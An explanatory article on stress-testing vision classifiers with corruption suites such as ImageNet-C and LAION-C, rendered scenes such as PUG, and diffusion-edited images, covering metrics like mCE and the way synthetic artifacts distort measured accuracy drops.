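# Stress-testing vision models with fixed corruption suites, rendered scenes and generated images, and how synthetic artifacts distort the results

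## What a stress test measures and how test images are made

A stress test of a vision model changes the test images in a chosen way, such as by varying the blur, viewpoint, background or type of scanner, and measures how the model's performance changes. Such tests are needed because a model can score well on ordinary test photographs and still fail on pictures that people find no harder. Testers can make the changed images with simple image processing, a 3D engine like those used in video games, or a generator, which is a trained model that edits or creates pictures. All of these methods can change more than the tester intended. A drop in performance may therefore come partly from the intended change and partly from the way the images were made, and a single accuracy figure does not show how much comes from each.

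### A dog sled with the wrong dogs

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled". *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used a generator to turn the huskies into schnauzers, and the model mislabeled the edited image. Its confidence in the correct label also dropped when the huskies were replaced with other popular sled-dog breeds, so the rarity of schnauzers as sled dogs doesn't fully explain the error. Breed should have no bearing on whether the picture shows a dog sled, but it evidently affected this model's answer, perhaps because few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling sleds.

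A classifier is a model that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list. "Label" also means the correct answer, which people normally attach to the image beforehand. The list here comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, which much of the field uses to train and test models. A test set is a group of labelled images that the developers kept out of training, and accuracy is the percentage of those images that the classifier labels correctly.

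Accuracy on test photographs may not reveal a fault like this one, because those photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. If most of the sleds in that source have huskies in front, huskies are a good cue for "dog sled" in both sets, and a model that relies on the dogs scores about as well as one that relies on the sled. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a similar medical case in which a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The marks raise the score on a test set that contains them, but they would normally be missing in a clinic, where the classifier is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement.

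Even without a misleading cue in the data, models that perform equally well on ordinary images can differ widely on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. This is called underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out images. The size of the effect depends on how the images are altered. When the experimenters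 strongly brightened the images instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

### Axis, severity and accuracy drop

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it meets later, such as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. A shift doesn't always lower performance. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's. Performance fell when they switched to Philips scanners and rose when they switched from Philips to the other manufacturer.

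The axis of a stress test is the property that the tester means to change, and severity is how strongly the image changes along it. Some axes vary by degree, such as snow, which can range from a light fall to almost burying an object, while others, such as the make of scanner, are categorical. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that severity is hard to choose in their own comparison tests, because a weak change may have no measurable effect and a strong one may degrade the image in ways that no real scanner would. The right level probably also differs between axes, datasets and models.

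The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. For the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the average drop was 75.9 − 19.7 = 56.2 points under the strongest pixelation and 75.9 − 60.7 = 15.2 points under the strongest brightening. (Some papers subtract the other way round. In the dog-sled study a loss of accuracy appears as a negative number.)

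Researchers do not quite agree on which changes count. D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" broadly, for any evaluation on specially designed inputs, including separate scores for subgroups of an existing test set. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, want images that differ visibly from the test set but keep their label and stay within the model's domain. That excludes adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make a model fail, and turning a photograph into a sketch. Prabhu and colleagues, however, do turn photographs into paintings and sculptures. They all agree that the label must stay the same, because otherwise there is no correct answer to score against.

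### Four ways of making the images

A fixed suite degrades photographs using a set list of operations, each at set severities. The best-known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 operations, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. Every model is tested on the same 75 combinations, so laboratories can compare scores and cannot select corruptions that favour a particular model. However, the fog is a computed pattern laid over the picture, and none of the operations can change the subject of a photograph, such as the breed of a dog.

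A 3D engine computes a rendered image from 3D models of objects and surroundings, along with settings that specify which object appears, its size, its surface and the viewing angle. In *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets that researchers at Meta made with a game engine, the same elephant can stand on a road or in a museum. If a classifier recognises it on the road but not in the museum, the surroundings caused the failure, because the object is identical in both pictures. That result may not hold for photographs of real elephants. The method also needs a 3D model of every object, and some changes are hard to render. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) gives snow as an example.

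An edited photograph, such as the schnauzer sled, is made from a real picture and a description of what should change. Stammel and colleagues give their generator a patient's chest X-ray and specify a different scanner type, and the generator estimates how the same chest would have looked on that scanner. Editing is useful because testers can compare every changed image with its original. They can see which pictures the model gets wrong only after the edit, and check what else the generator changed.

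Test images can also be generated from text alone. Sivakumar and colleagues begin with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", have a language model add a companion object, an adjective or a setting, and generate an image from the longer caption. Each round of edits starts from the caption whose image was hardest for a weaker classifier. Image classification accuracy fell by about 45% for a group of classifiers that included several much stronger than ResNet-50. Because the images were selected for difficulty, this drop is weak evidence of how often such a classifier would fail on ordinary photographs of dragonflies. The generated images also have no original photographs to be paired with, so the comparison is between average accuracy on two sets of images.

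### Inside a latent diffusion generator

Much of the work on edited and generated test images relies on Stable Diffusion or its relatives, which are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. Three parts of it matter for stress testing.

The autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each. Encoding and then decoding an image $x$ gives $D(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder. Rombach and colleagues designed the compression to discard fine detail that people barely perceive and keep the rest,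 so the restored image looks like the original but doesn't match it pixel for pixel.

Denoising produces new content. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, defined a process that gradually adds random noise to an image, over 1,000 steps in their experiments, until nothing of the image remains. They trained a network to predict the noise in a noisy image, given the step number. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards, subtracting part of the predicted noise at each step until a clean image is left. Rombach and colleagues applied this procedure to latents instead of pixels, which needs much less computation. The program adds and removes noise on the small grid of latents, and the decoder turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass.

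A text prompt steers the denoising. A separate network converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and a mechanism called cross-attention feeds them into the denoising network. For each location on the grid, cross-attention computes how relevant each piece of the text is and mixes in the corresponding vectors in that proportion. This lets the word "schnauzer" shape the region where a dog is forming. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that every word takes effect, or that a word affects only the region it describes. Prabhu and colleagues note that changing one word of a prompt can change the whole picture dramatically, and they had to add further techniques to preserve the rest of the photograph.

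To edit a real photograph, such a system encodes it, alters the latent and decodes the result. The decoder redraws the entire picture, including the parts outside the edit, and *DinoLizer* (2025) describes the traces that the autoencoder leaves in those parts. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) estimates that encoding and decoding alone account for about 97% of the change in fine and coarse pixel patterns outside the edited region.

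### Where an accuracy drop can come from

A counterfactual image is a version of an image with one property changed and, if the method works as intended, everything else the same. The two elephants come close to this ideal. Some researchers, including Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) in *Dataset Interfaces*, use the term more loosely. Their counterfactual examples need not be made from a particular photograph, but must fit the original collection in every respect except the specified change.

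A synthetic artifact is any difference in an image that comes from how someone made it rather than from the intended change. Some artifacts are low-level traces, which are fine pixel patterns, often invisible to people, like those the decoder leaves. Others are unintended changes to the visible content. When Prabhu and colleagues used a generator to turn a woman into a lifeguard, it also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender.

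An accuracy drop can have four sources. One is the intended change, which is what the tester hopes to measure. For example, accuracy may drop when the breed of the dogs changes because the model depends on breed.

Generated images can also contain unintended changes that affect accuracy more than the intended one. Vendrow and colleagues tested whether an ImageNet classifier could recognise a plate lying in grass. On images that Stable Diffusion made from the plain prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", accuracy was 2%. They then made images that matched ImageNet's own plates more closely, and accuracy was 90% without the grass and 75% with it. Accuracy was so low with the plain prompt because almost all of its plates were empty, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. On matched images of empty plates, accuracy was 6%. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and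 without food, on a table and in grass, and the results supported the same conclusion. A tester who compared the 2% with the 90% would have blamed the grass for a drop of 88 points, but grass lowered accuracy by only 15 points on the matched images.

The label may also no longer be correct. One edit by Prabhu and colleagues turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labeled "space bar". Staplers have no space bar, so a classifier that stops giving that answer is correct, but the scoring counts it as an error.

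Finally, how an image is made can affect accuracy even when the tester requests no change along any axis. Dünkel and colleagues generated plain, unshifted pictures of 100 ImageNet categories in two ways. ResNet-50 reached 68% on pictures from ordinary prompts and 74% on pictures from prompts tuned to resemble ImageNet. Since neither set included a requested shift, the six-point gap reflects only how the pictures were made, though it is unclear from these figures whether visible content or low-level traces caused it. But ResNet-50 scored 79.86% both before and after Prabhu and colleagues passed their original photographs through the generator without requesting an edit.

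## Running a fixed corruption suite

A fixed suite corrupts photographs with a short program instead of a generator. The program leaves the subject of each photograph alone, which rules out most unintended changes to the content. The remaining problems are harder to see. The way a laboratory saves and resizes the images can lower accuracy by itself, and a model's training data may already contain corruptions similar to those in the test.

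### The 15 operations in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers commonly use for testing. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, scattered pixels of the wrong colour that bit errors can cause.
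- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

With five severities each, that makes 3.75 million test images. Some operations are partly random (each photograph gets its own fog cloud, for example), but laboratories can download the finished files and test every model on the same images.

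Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. The test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, and a model trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). They also released ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, to measure how often a model's prediction changes.

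### Corruption error, absolute and relative

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error adds up the model's errors over the five severities and divides by the errors of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

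Dividing by AlexNet's error puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under brightness changes, so a plain average would give more weight to the noise. The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Relative Corruption Error first subtracts each model's error on the clean photographs:

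$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

This is the model's average accuracy drop divided by AlexNet's. The Relative mCE is again the mean over the 15 corruptions.

Corruption Error and Relative Corruption Error can rank the same models in opposite orders. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gets 30.2% of clean photographs wrong, and ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. Under pixelation, averaged over the severities, the error rates are about 57% for ResNet-18, 55% for ResNet-50 and 72% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 therefore has the better Corruption Error, 77% against 80% for ResNet-18. But pixelation lowers accuracy by about 27 points for ResNet-18, 31 for ResNet-50 and 28 for AlexNet, so ResNet-18 has the better relative figure, 97% against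 111%. The ranking also reverses over all 15 corruptions, where ResNet-50 has a better mCE than ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly worse Relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9).

mCE is useful for choosing a model to use on poor photographs, because it measures the mistakes the model will make. The relative measure comes closer to measuring the effect of the corruption, but it favours models with little accuracy to lose. If a corruption is so strong that every model's accuracy falls to near zero, the model that was most accurate on clean images has the largest drop. It makes sense to report clean accuracy alongside either measure.

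The main finding in 2019 was the contrast between mCE and Relative mCE. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but Relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate but hardly more robust in themselves. Some newer designs improved on both measures, including ResNeXt-50, with an mCE of 68.2 and a Relative mCE of 88.6.

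Those numbers are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image encoder trained without labels, reports an mCE of 19.6 for a single linear layer trained on the encoder's output to predict ImageNet's labels. Since AlexNet gets about 79% of corrupted images wrong on average, that means very roughly 15% wrong, against 11.6% on clean photographs. Clean accuracy does not explain the whole improvement. SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images paired with text, is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs (89.1% to 88.4%) but has an mCE of 30.0. The newer encoders also took in larger images than the 2019 models and learned from collections far larger than ImageNet, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

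An mCE also means little without its reference model, and recent papers have replaced AlexNet with other models. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides each model's errors by those of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text, and used the least accurate model on each set of questions as the reference. A score of 63 in that study therefore can't be compared with a score of 63 on ImageNet-C.

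Changing the reference has not fixed the ranking problem. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B had a better mCE than the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, 70.8 to 77.5. But averaged over all the corruptions, the larger model lost about 2.5 points of accuracy and the smaller one about 1.9. The larger model made fewer mistakes only because it was more accurate on the uncorrupted images to begin with.

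### What the pairing secures

A tester can compare every corrupted image with its original, as with an edited photograph, but also knows exactly which operation separates the two and can rerun the program with one setting changed. The program takes almost no compute, and nobody has to describe a scene in 3D or check whether a generated image matches its prompt. Most of the compute goes into running the model on millions of images, so many researchers use a subset.

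The label normally stays correct as well, because blurring a photo of a typewriter doesn't change what the object is. At the highest severities, though, the corruption can hide the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because this happens often at that level. Misclassifying such an image doesn't reveal a fixable weakness in the classifier, but the standard mCE still gives severity 5 the same weight as the other severities.

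A corruption's severity level can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 graded operations at three strengths and seven on-or-off changes, for a total of 133 settings. On average across nine of the models, the strongest darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while the weakest glass blur, which looks mild to a person, lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging the image from a lower resolution was worst, with drops of up to 34 points. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the cause lies in the models' vision encoders, which cut a picture into small patches whose contents some operations disturb.

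Glass blur, strangely, did more harm at low strength than at high strength. This could be a real property of the models or a result of the settings the researchers chose for each level, so it is worth inspecting the images before trying to explain it. The mirror-image tests call for similar caution. Flipping the pictures left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points, but if a question asks which object is on the left, the flip changes the correct answer, so some of that drop may come from errors in the test.

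### Artifacts without a generator

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image with added fog therefore also has some compression damage, although compression is supposed to be a separate corruption. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) measured the effect by testing the same classifiers on the released files and on images corrupted in memory just before the test.

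An Inception v3 classifier with 75.9% accuracy on clean photographs scored 67.3% under the mildest fog when the program added it in memory, and 61.3% on the released files. Accuracy therefore fell 8.6 points in memory and 14.6 points on the released files, so about 40% of the larger drop does not come from the fog. The paper attributes the gap to JPEG compression. Resizing may also contribute, since the suite comes in several image sizes and Inception v3 takes larger inputs than most classifiers of its time.

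The artifact can also reverse a conclusion about training. The same study trained a second Inception v3 on images with added Gaussian noise. When the test corruptions were applied in memory, this training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the released files, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%, presumably because compression altered the fine grain that the model had learned to ignore. For contrast changes at severity 3, training on noise lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 47.6% in memory but appeared to raise it slightly on the files, from 42.0% to 42.4%.

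*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats "Gaussian noise in memory" and "Gaussian noise on disk" as two separate corruptions. The simplest remedy is to apply the corruptions in memory or save the results in a lossless format, and to state which.

Resizing needs the same care, because shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of the noise. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested models that took images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so it used a separate edition of the suite. The constants that a program uses to rescale pixel values can also affect the results. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP models were more vulnerable to Gaussian noise than other models with almost the same architecture. Most of the difference came from these constants,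 and replacing CLIP's with another common set made the models more robust.

Some corruptions also only loosely match their names. ImageNet-C makes its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to generate random cloud-like textures. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the program has no information about distance. A later suite, 3D Common Corruptions, estimates it. A drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C's fog images measures sensitivity to a pale, cloudy overlay, and how far that result carries over to a foggy road has to be tested.

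### Practising for the test

Developers often train on altered copies of their photographs, a practice called data augmentation. The rule against training on ImageNet-C's own corruptions allows any other alterations, including ones that look nearly the same. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that training on similar alterations can improve a classifier's results on a corruption. In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each image, which resemble motion blur. These classifiers did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, although none of their training images had motion blur. Classifiers trained with colour changes did not improve.

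To measure resemblance, they ran images through an ordinary classifier and took the numbers in its last hidden layer as a description of each picture, written $\hat f(x)$. An alteration $t$ then has a description of its own, the average shift that it causes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

The obvious next step would be to compare the average training alteration with the average test corruption. This turns out to predict errors badly. When the researchers trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the classifier handled impulse noise well until almost none of the training images contained it. A few similar examples are enough. They therefore defined the Minimal Sample Distance as the distance from the average corruption to the closest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the training alterations:

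$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

They tried 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so closer training alterations generally went with fewer errors. Brightness was a clear exception.

This analysis used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that robustness at that size does not predict robustness on larger images. Mintun and colleagues also ran a more direct test on full-sized images. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten that lay furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They called the new suite ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with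 a bar over the C, and set its severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on it as on ImageNet-C. If a training method gives general robustness, its gain on ImageNet-C should carry over to ImageNet-C-bar.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
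| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, look equally good on ImageNet-C alone. On other corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. A method overfits to a suite when it improves the score on that suite far more than it improves robustness to other corruptions, as Patch Gaussian did.

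Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new suite, and one small transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. But ten corruptions are few enough that removing two, a noise pattern and the checkerboard, would have left AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian scoring almost exactly the same as ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as developers hold back images. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are unsuitable because they resemble the other 15. ImageNet-C-bar is still in use. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to make small vision transformers more efficient, reports accuracies of around 50% on it at the highest severity.

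### When the training data already contains the damage

Holding back corruptions from training works if the developer knows what the model trained on. But models trained on billions of web images have already seen blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes and badly compressed pictures, even if nobody added corruptions to the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar images.

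Their replacement uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web, each at five intensities. They sorted ImageNet categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test, and checked by hand that no picture fitted two classes. Each class has 273 photographs, and applying every distortion at every intensity gives 131,040 images. They tuned the highest intensity until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing.

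Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each image to click on one of 16 icons, giving 11,400 trials. The table shows average accuracy over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models with individually listed results, and the model with that score varies by row.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
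|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
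| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and averaging the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models on distorted images.

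The comparison with people is uneven because each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six, while the best model comes from a longer list. The models' largest leads are also on tests where they may be using something other than the object. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the strip of background still visible. Testers would count this as a fault in a test of backgrounds. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's.

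To test whether the images are impossible to recognize at the top intensities, Li and colleagues trained one large model on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so most of the images evidently still contain enough information to identify the object. The strongest stickers are an exception, as the model got only 14.3% of those images right even after training.

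The evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar is weaker than the evidence that it is difficult. Li and colleagues compared each suite with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, a program describes every image with the features of a trained encoder and then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

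The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is further from typical web images, at least as a CLIP encoder represents them. But this distance compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that a handful of similar training images can be enough to improve a model's performance on a corruption. Photographic mosaics are a familiar kind of poster, and a collection of billions of images may well include some.

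Exposure doesn't explain everything about ImageNet-C scores either. CLIP also learned from web images but is weak under Gaussian noise, so training on noisy pictures doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. The two suites still largely agree, with a Kendall correlation of 0.66 between their rankings of 40 models. They put roughly five out of six pairs of models in the same order.

LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models, but they also resemble nothing in deployment. No camera produces a luminance checkerboard, and no hospital scanner covers an image with stars. Li and colleagues openly accept this, arguing that any realistic corruption is probably in the training data already. Testing whether a model can handle kinds of damage it wasn't trained on does require something like LAION-C, since prior exposure would spoil the test. But exposure is no objection when the tester wants to know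 whether a model will work with a shaky camera. A model that copes with motion blur because it was trained on many blurred photographs still copes with motion blur, and its score on mosaics is weak evidence of whether it can.

LAION-C will probably not stay novel, either. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but the code is public. *Back to Source* (2026) already uses its distortions in research on test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the images it receives during the test.

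## Rendering test images with a 3D engine

A 3D engine can show the back of an object or move it to another room, and the tester knows exactly which settings differ between two images. Image processing can blur or recolour a photograph but can't make these changes, because a photograph records only one side of an object, in one place and under one light. The tester still has to find out whether a classifier that fails on rendered images would also fail on photographs.

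### From a list of settings to a picture

The first step is to collect 3D models. Each consists of a mesh (a surface made of small polygons) and information about its colour and finish. Environments such as a street or a museum are larger models of the same kind. For *PUG*, the Meta researchers got models from a marketplace for game developers and from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models.

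The tester then chooses the settings for each scene. For PUG: Animals, one of the four PUG datasets, a Python program sends these settings to the game engine Unreal Engine, which returns an image in about a second. Nobody has to label the image, since the animal is one of the settings. The tester can change one property by editing its setting and rendering the scene again.

Separate control is possible because the properties enter the calculation separately. The rendering equation, which game engines approximate, gives the light $L_o$ that leaves a point $\mathbf{x}$ on a surface in the direction of the camera, $\omega_o$:

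$$L_o(\mathbf{x},\omega_o)=\int_{\Omega} f_r(\mathbf{x},\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\mathbf{x},\omega_i)\,\max(0,\omega_i\cdot\mathbf{n})\,d\omega_i$$

The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction $\omega_i$. $L_i$ is the amount of light arriving, $f_r$ is how the material reflects it, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction the surface faces. Repainting an object changes $f_r$ but not the lamps. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation to sort the visual difficulties that robots meet into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, but its test set was made by selecting, editing and taking pictures, not by rendering scenes.

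### Every combination, or one change at a time

PUG: Animals has 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, and it contains every combination:

$$70\times 64\times 3\times 4\times 4=215{,}040\ \text{images}$$

Statisticians call this a full factorial design. Each background appears with the same 70 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 3,360 combinations of the other settings. If accuracy is lower in the museum than on the road, the reason can't be that the museum images had smaller animals or harder camera angles. Photographs of elephants in museums are rare and mostly show stuffed animals, so this balance can't be guaranteed in a collection of photographs.

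A full crossing also reveals interactions, where the effect of one axis depends on another. Let $A_{b,s}$ be the accuracy with background $b$ and size $s$. The interaction between background and size is the difference between two accuracy drops:

$$(A_{\text{road,small}}-A_{\text{museum,small}})-(A_{\text{road,large}}-A_{\text{museum,large}})$$

Suppose a museum setting lowers accuracy from 70% to 40% for small animals and from 90% to 85% for large ones. The average drop of 17.5 points is far from both the 30-point drop for small animals and the 5-point drop for large ones. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) found a similar case with a rendered orange. ResNet-18 generally recognised it well at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

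The disadvantage of rendering every combination of settings is that it takes 3,072 images per animal, whereas changing one setting at a time from a default scene would take 72. PUG: ImageNet, which tests classifiers trained on ImageNet, changes one setting at a time. It has 88,328 images, 122 for each of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories. Rendering every combination would have taken millions of images per object. Without those combinations, the dataset can't show whether a classifier that handles small objects and busy backgrounds separately can also handle them together.

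### Animals in unfamiliar places

The Meta researchers trained a ResNet-50 on PUG: Animals with 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. Accuracy was over 99% on the training images and 80% on the new backgrounds. Accuracy on new backgrounds was much lower when they trained on 30 backgrounds and tested on the other 34. Since the network had learned from rendered images, the rendered look can't explain these drops. But the 99% comes from images the network had trained on, so part of the difference may come from memorising those images rather than from the change of background. Testing on randomly held-out images with familiar backgrounds would separate the two effects.

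The researchers then trained the network with a few of the animals shown on every background. Surprisingly, this lowered accuracy for the other animals, perhaps because the network learned to associate the extra backgrounds with the few animals shown on them. In contrast, showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy on the rest. Training on animals shown at medium size carried over well to small and large sizes, while training only on small ones carried over less well.

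### Classifiers trained on photographs

Classifiers can be tested on PUG: ImageNet without retraining. The table shows accuracy for three of them, averaged over the settings on each axis. Swin is a transformer, a type of network that compares patches of the image with one another. The CLIP model is one of the larger versions.

| Images | ResNet-50 (%) | Swin (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
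| ImageNet photographs | 81.5 | 83.6 | 72.8 |
| Camera circles the object | 38.1 | 56.0 | 52.3 |
| Camera rolls | 26.9 | 41.8 | 35.7 |
| Object turns on the spot | 38.0 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Object rolls over | 22.9 | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| Size | 35.7 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Light | 13.6 | 19.1 | 4.3 |

The right baseline for measuring an accuracy drop would be accuracy on the same objects rendered at their default settings. The first row contains photographs and the others contain rendered images, so the difference between the first row and any other also includes the effect of rendering and of any poor 3D models. For ResNet-50 and size, this difference is 45.8 points.

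The light row is also hard to interpret. The researchers varied most properties in front of plain salt flats, but they varied the light inside an opera house, mostly using strong colours such as pure red or blue. CLIP's 4.3% therefore reflects both coloured light and a different background, and is weak evidence of how CLIP would handle a dim room.

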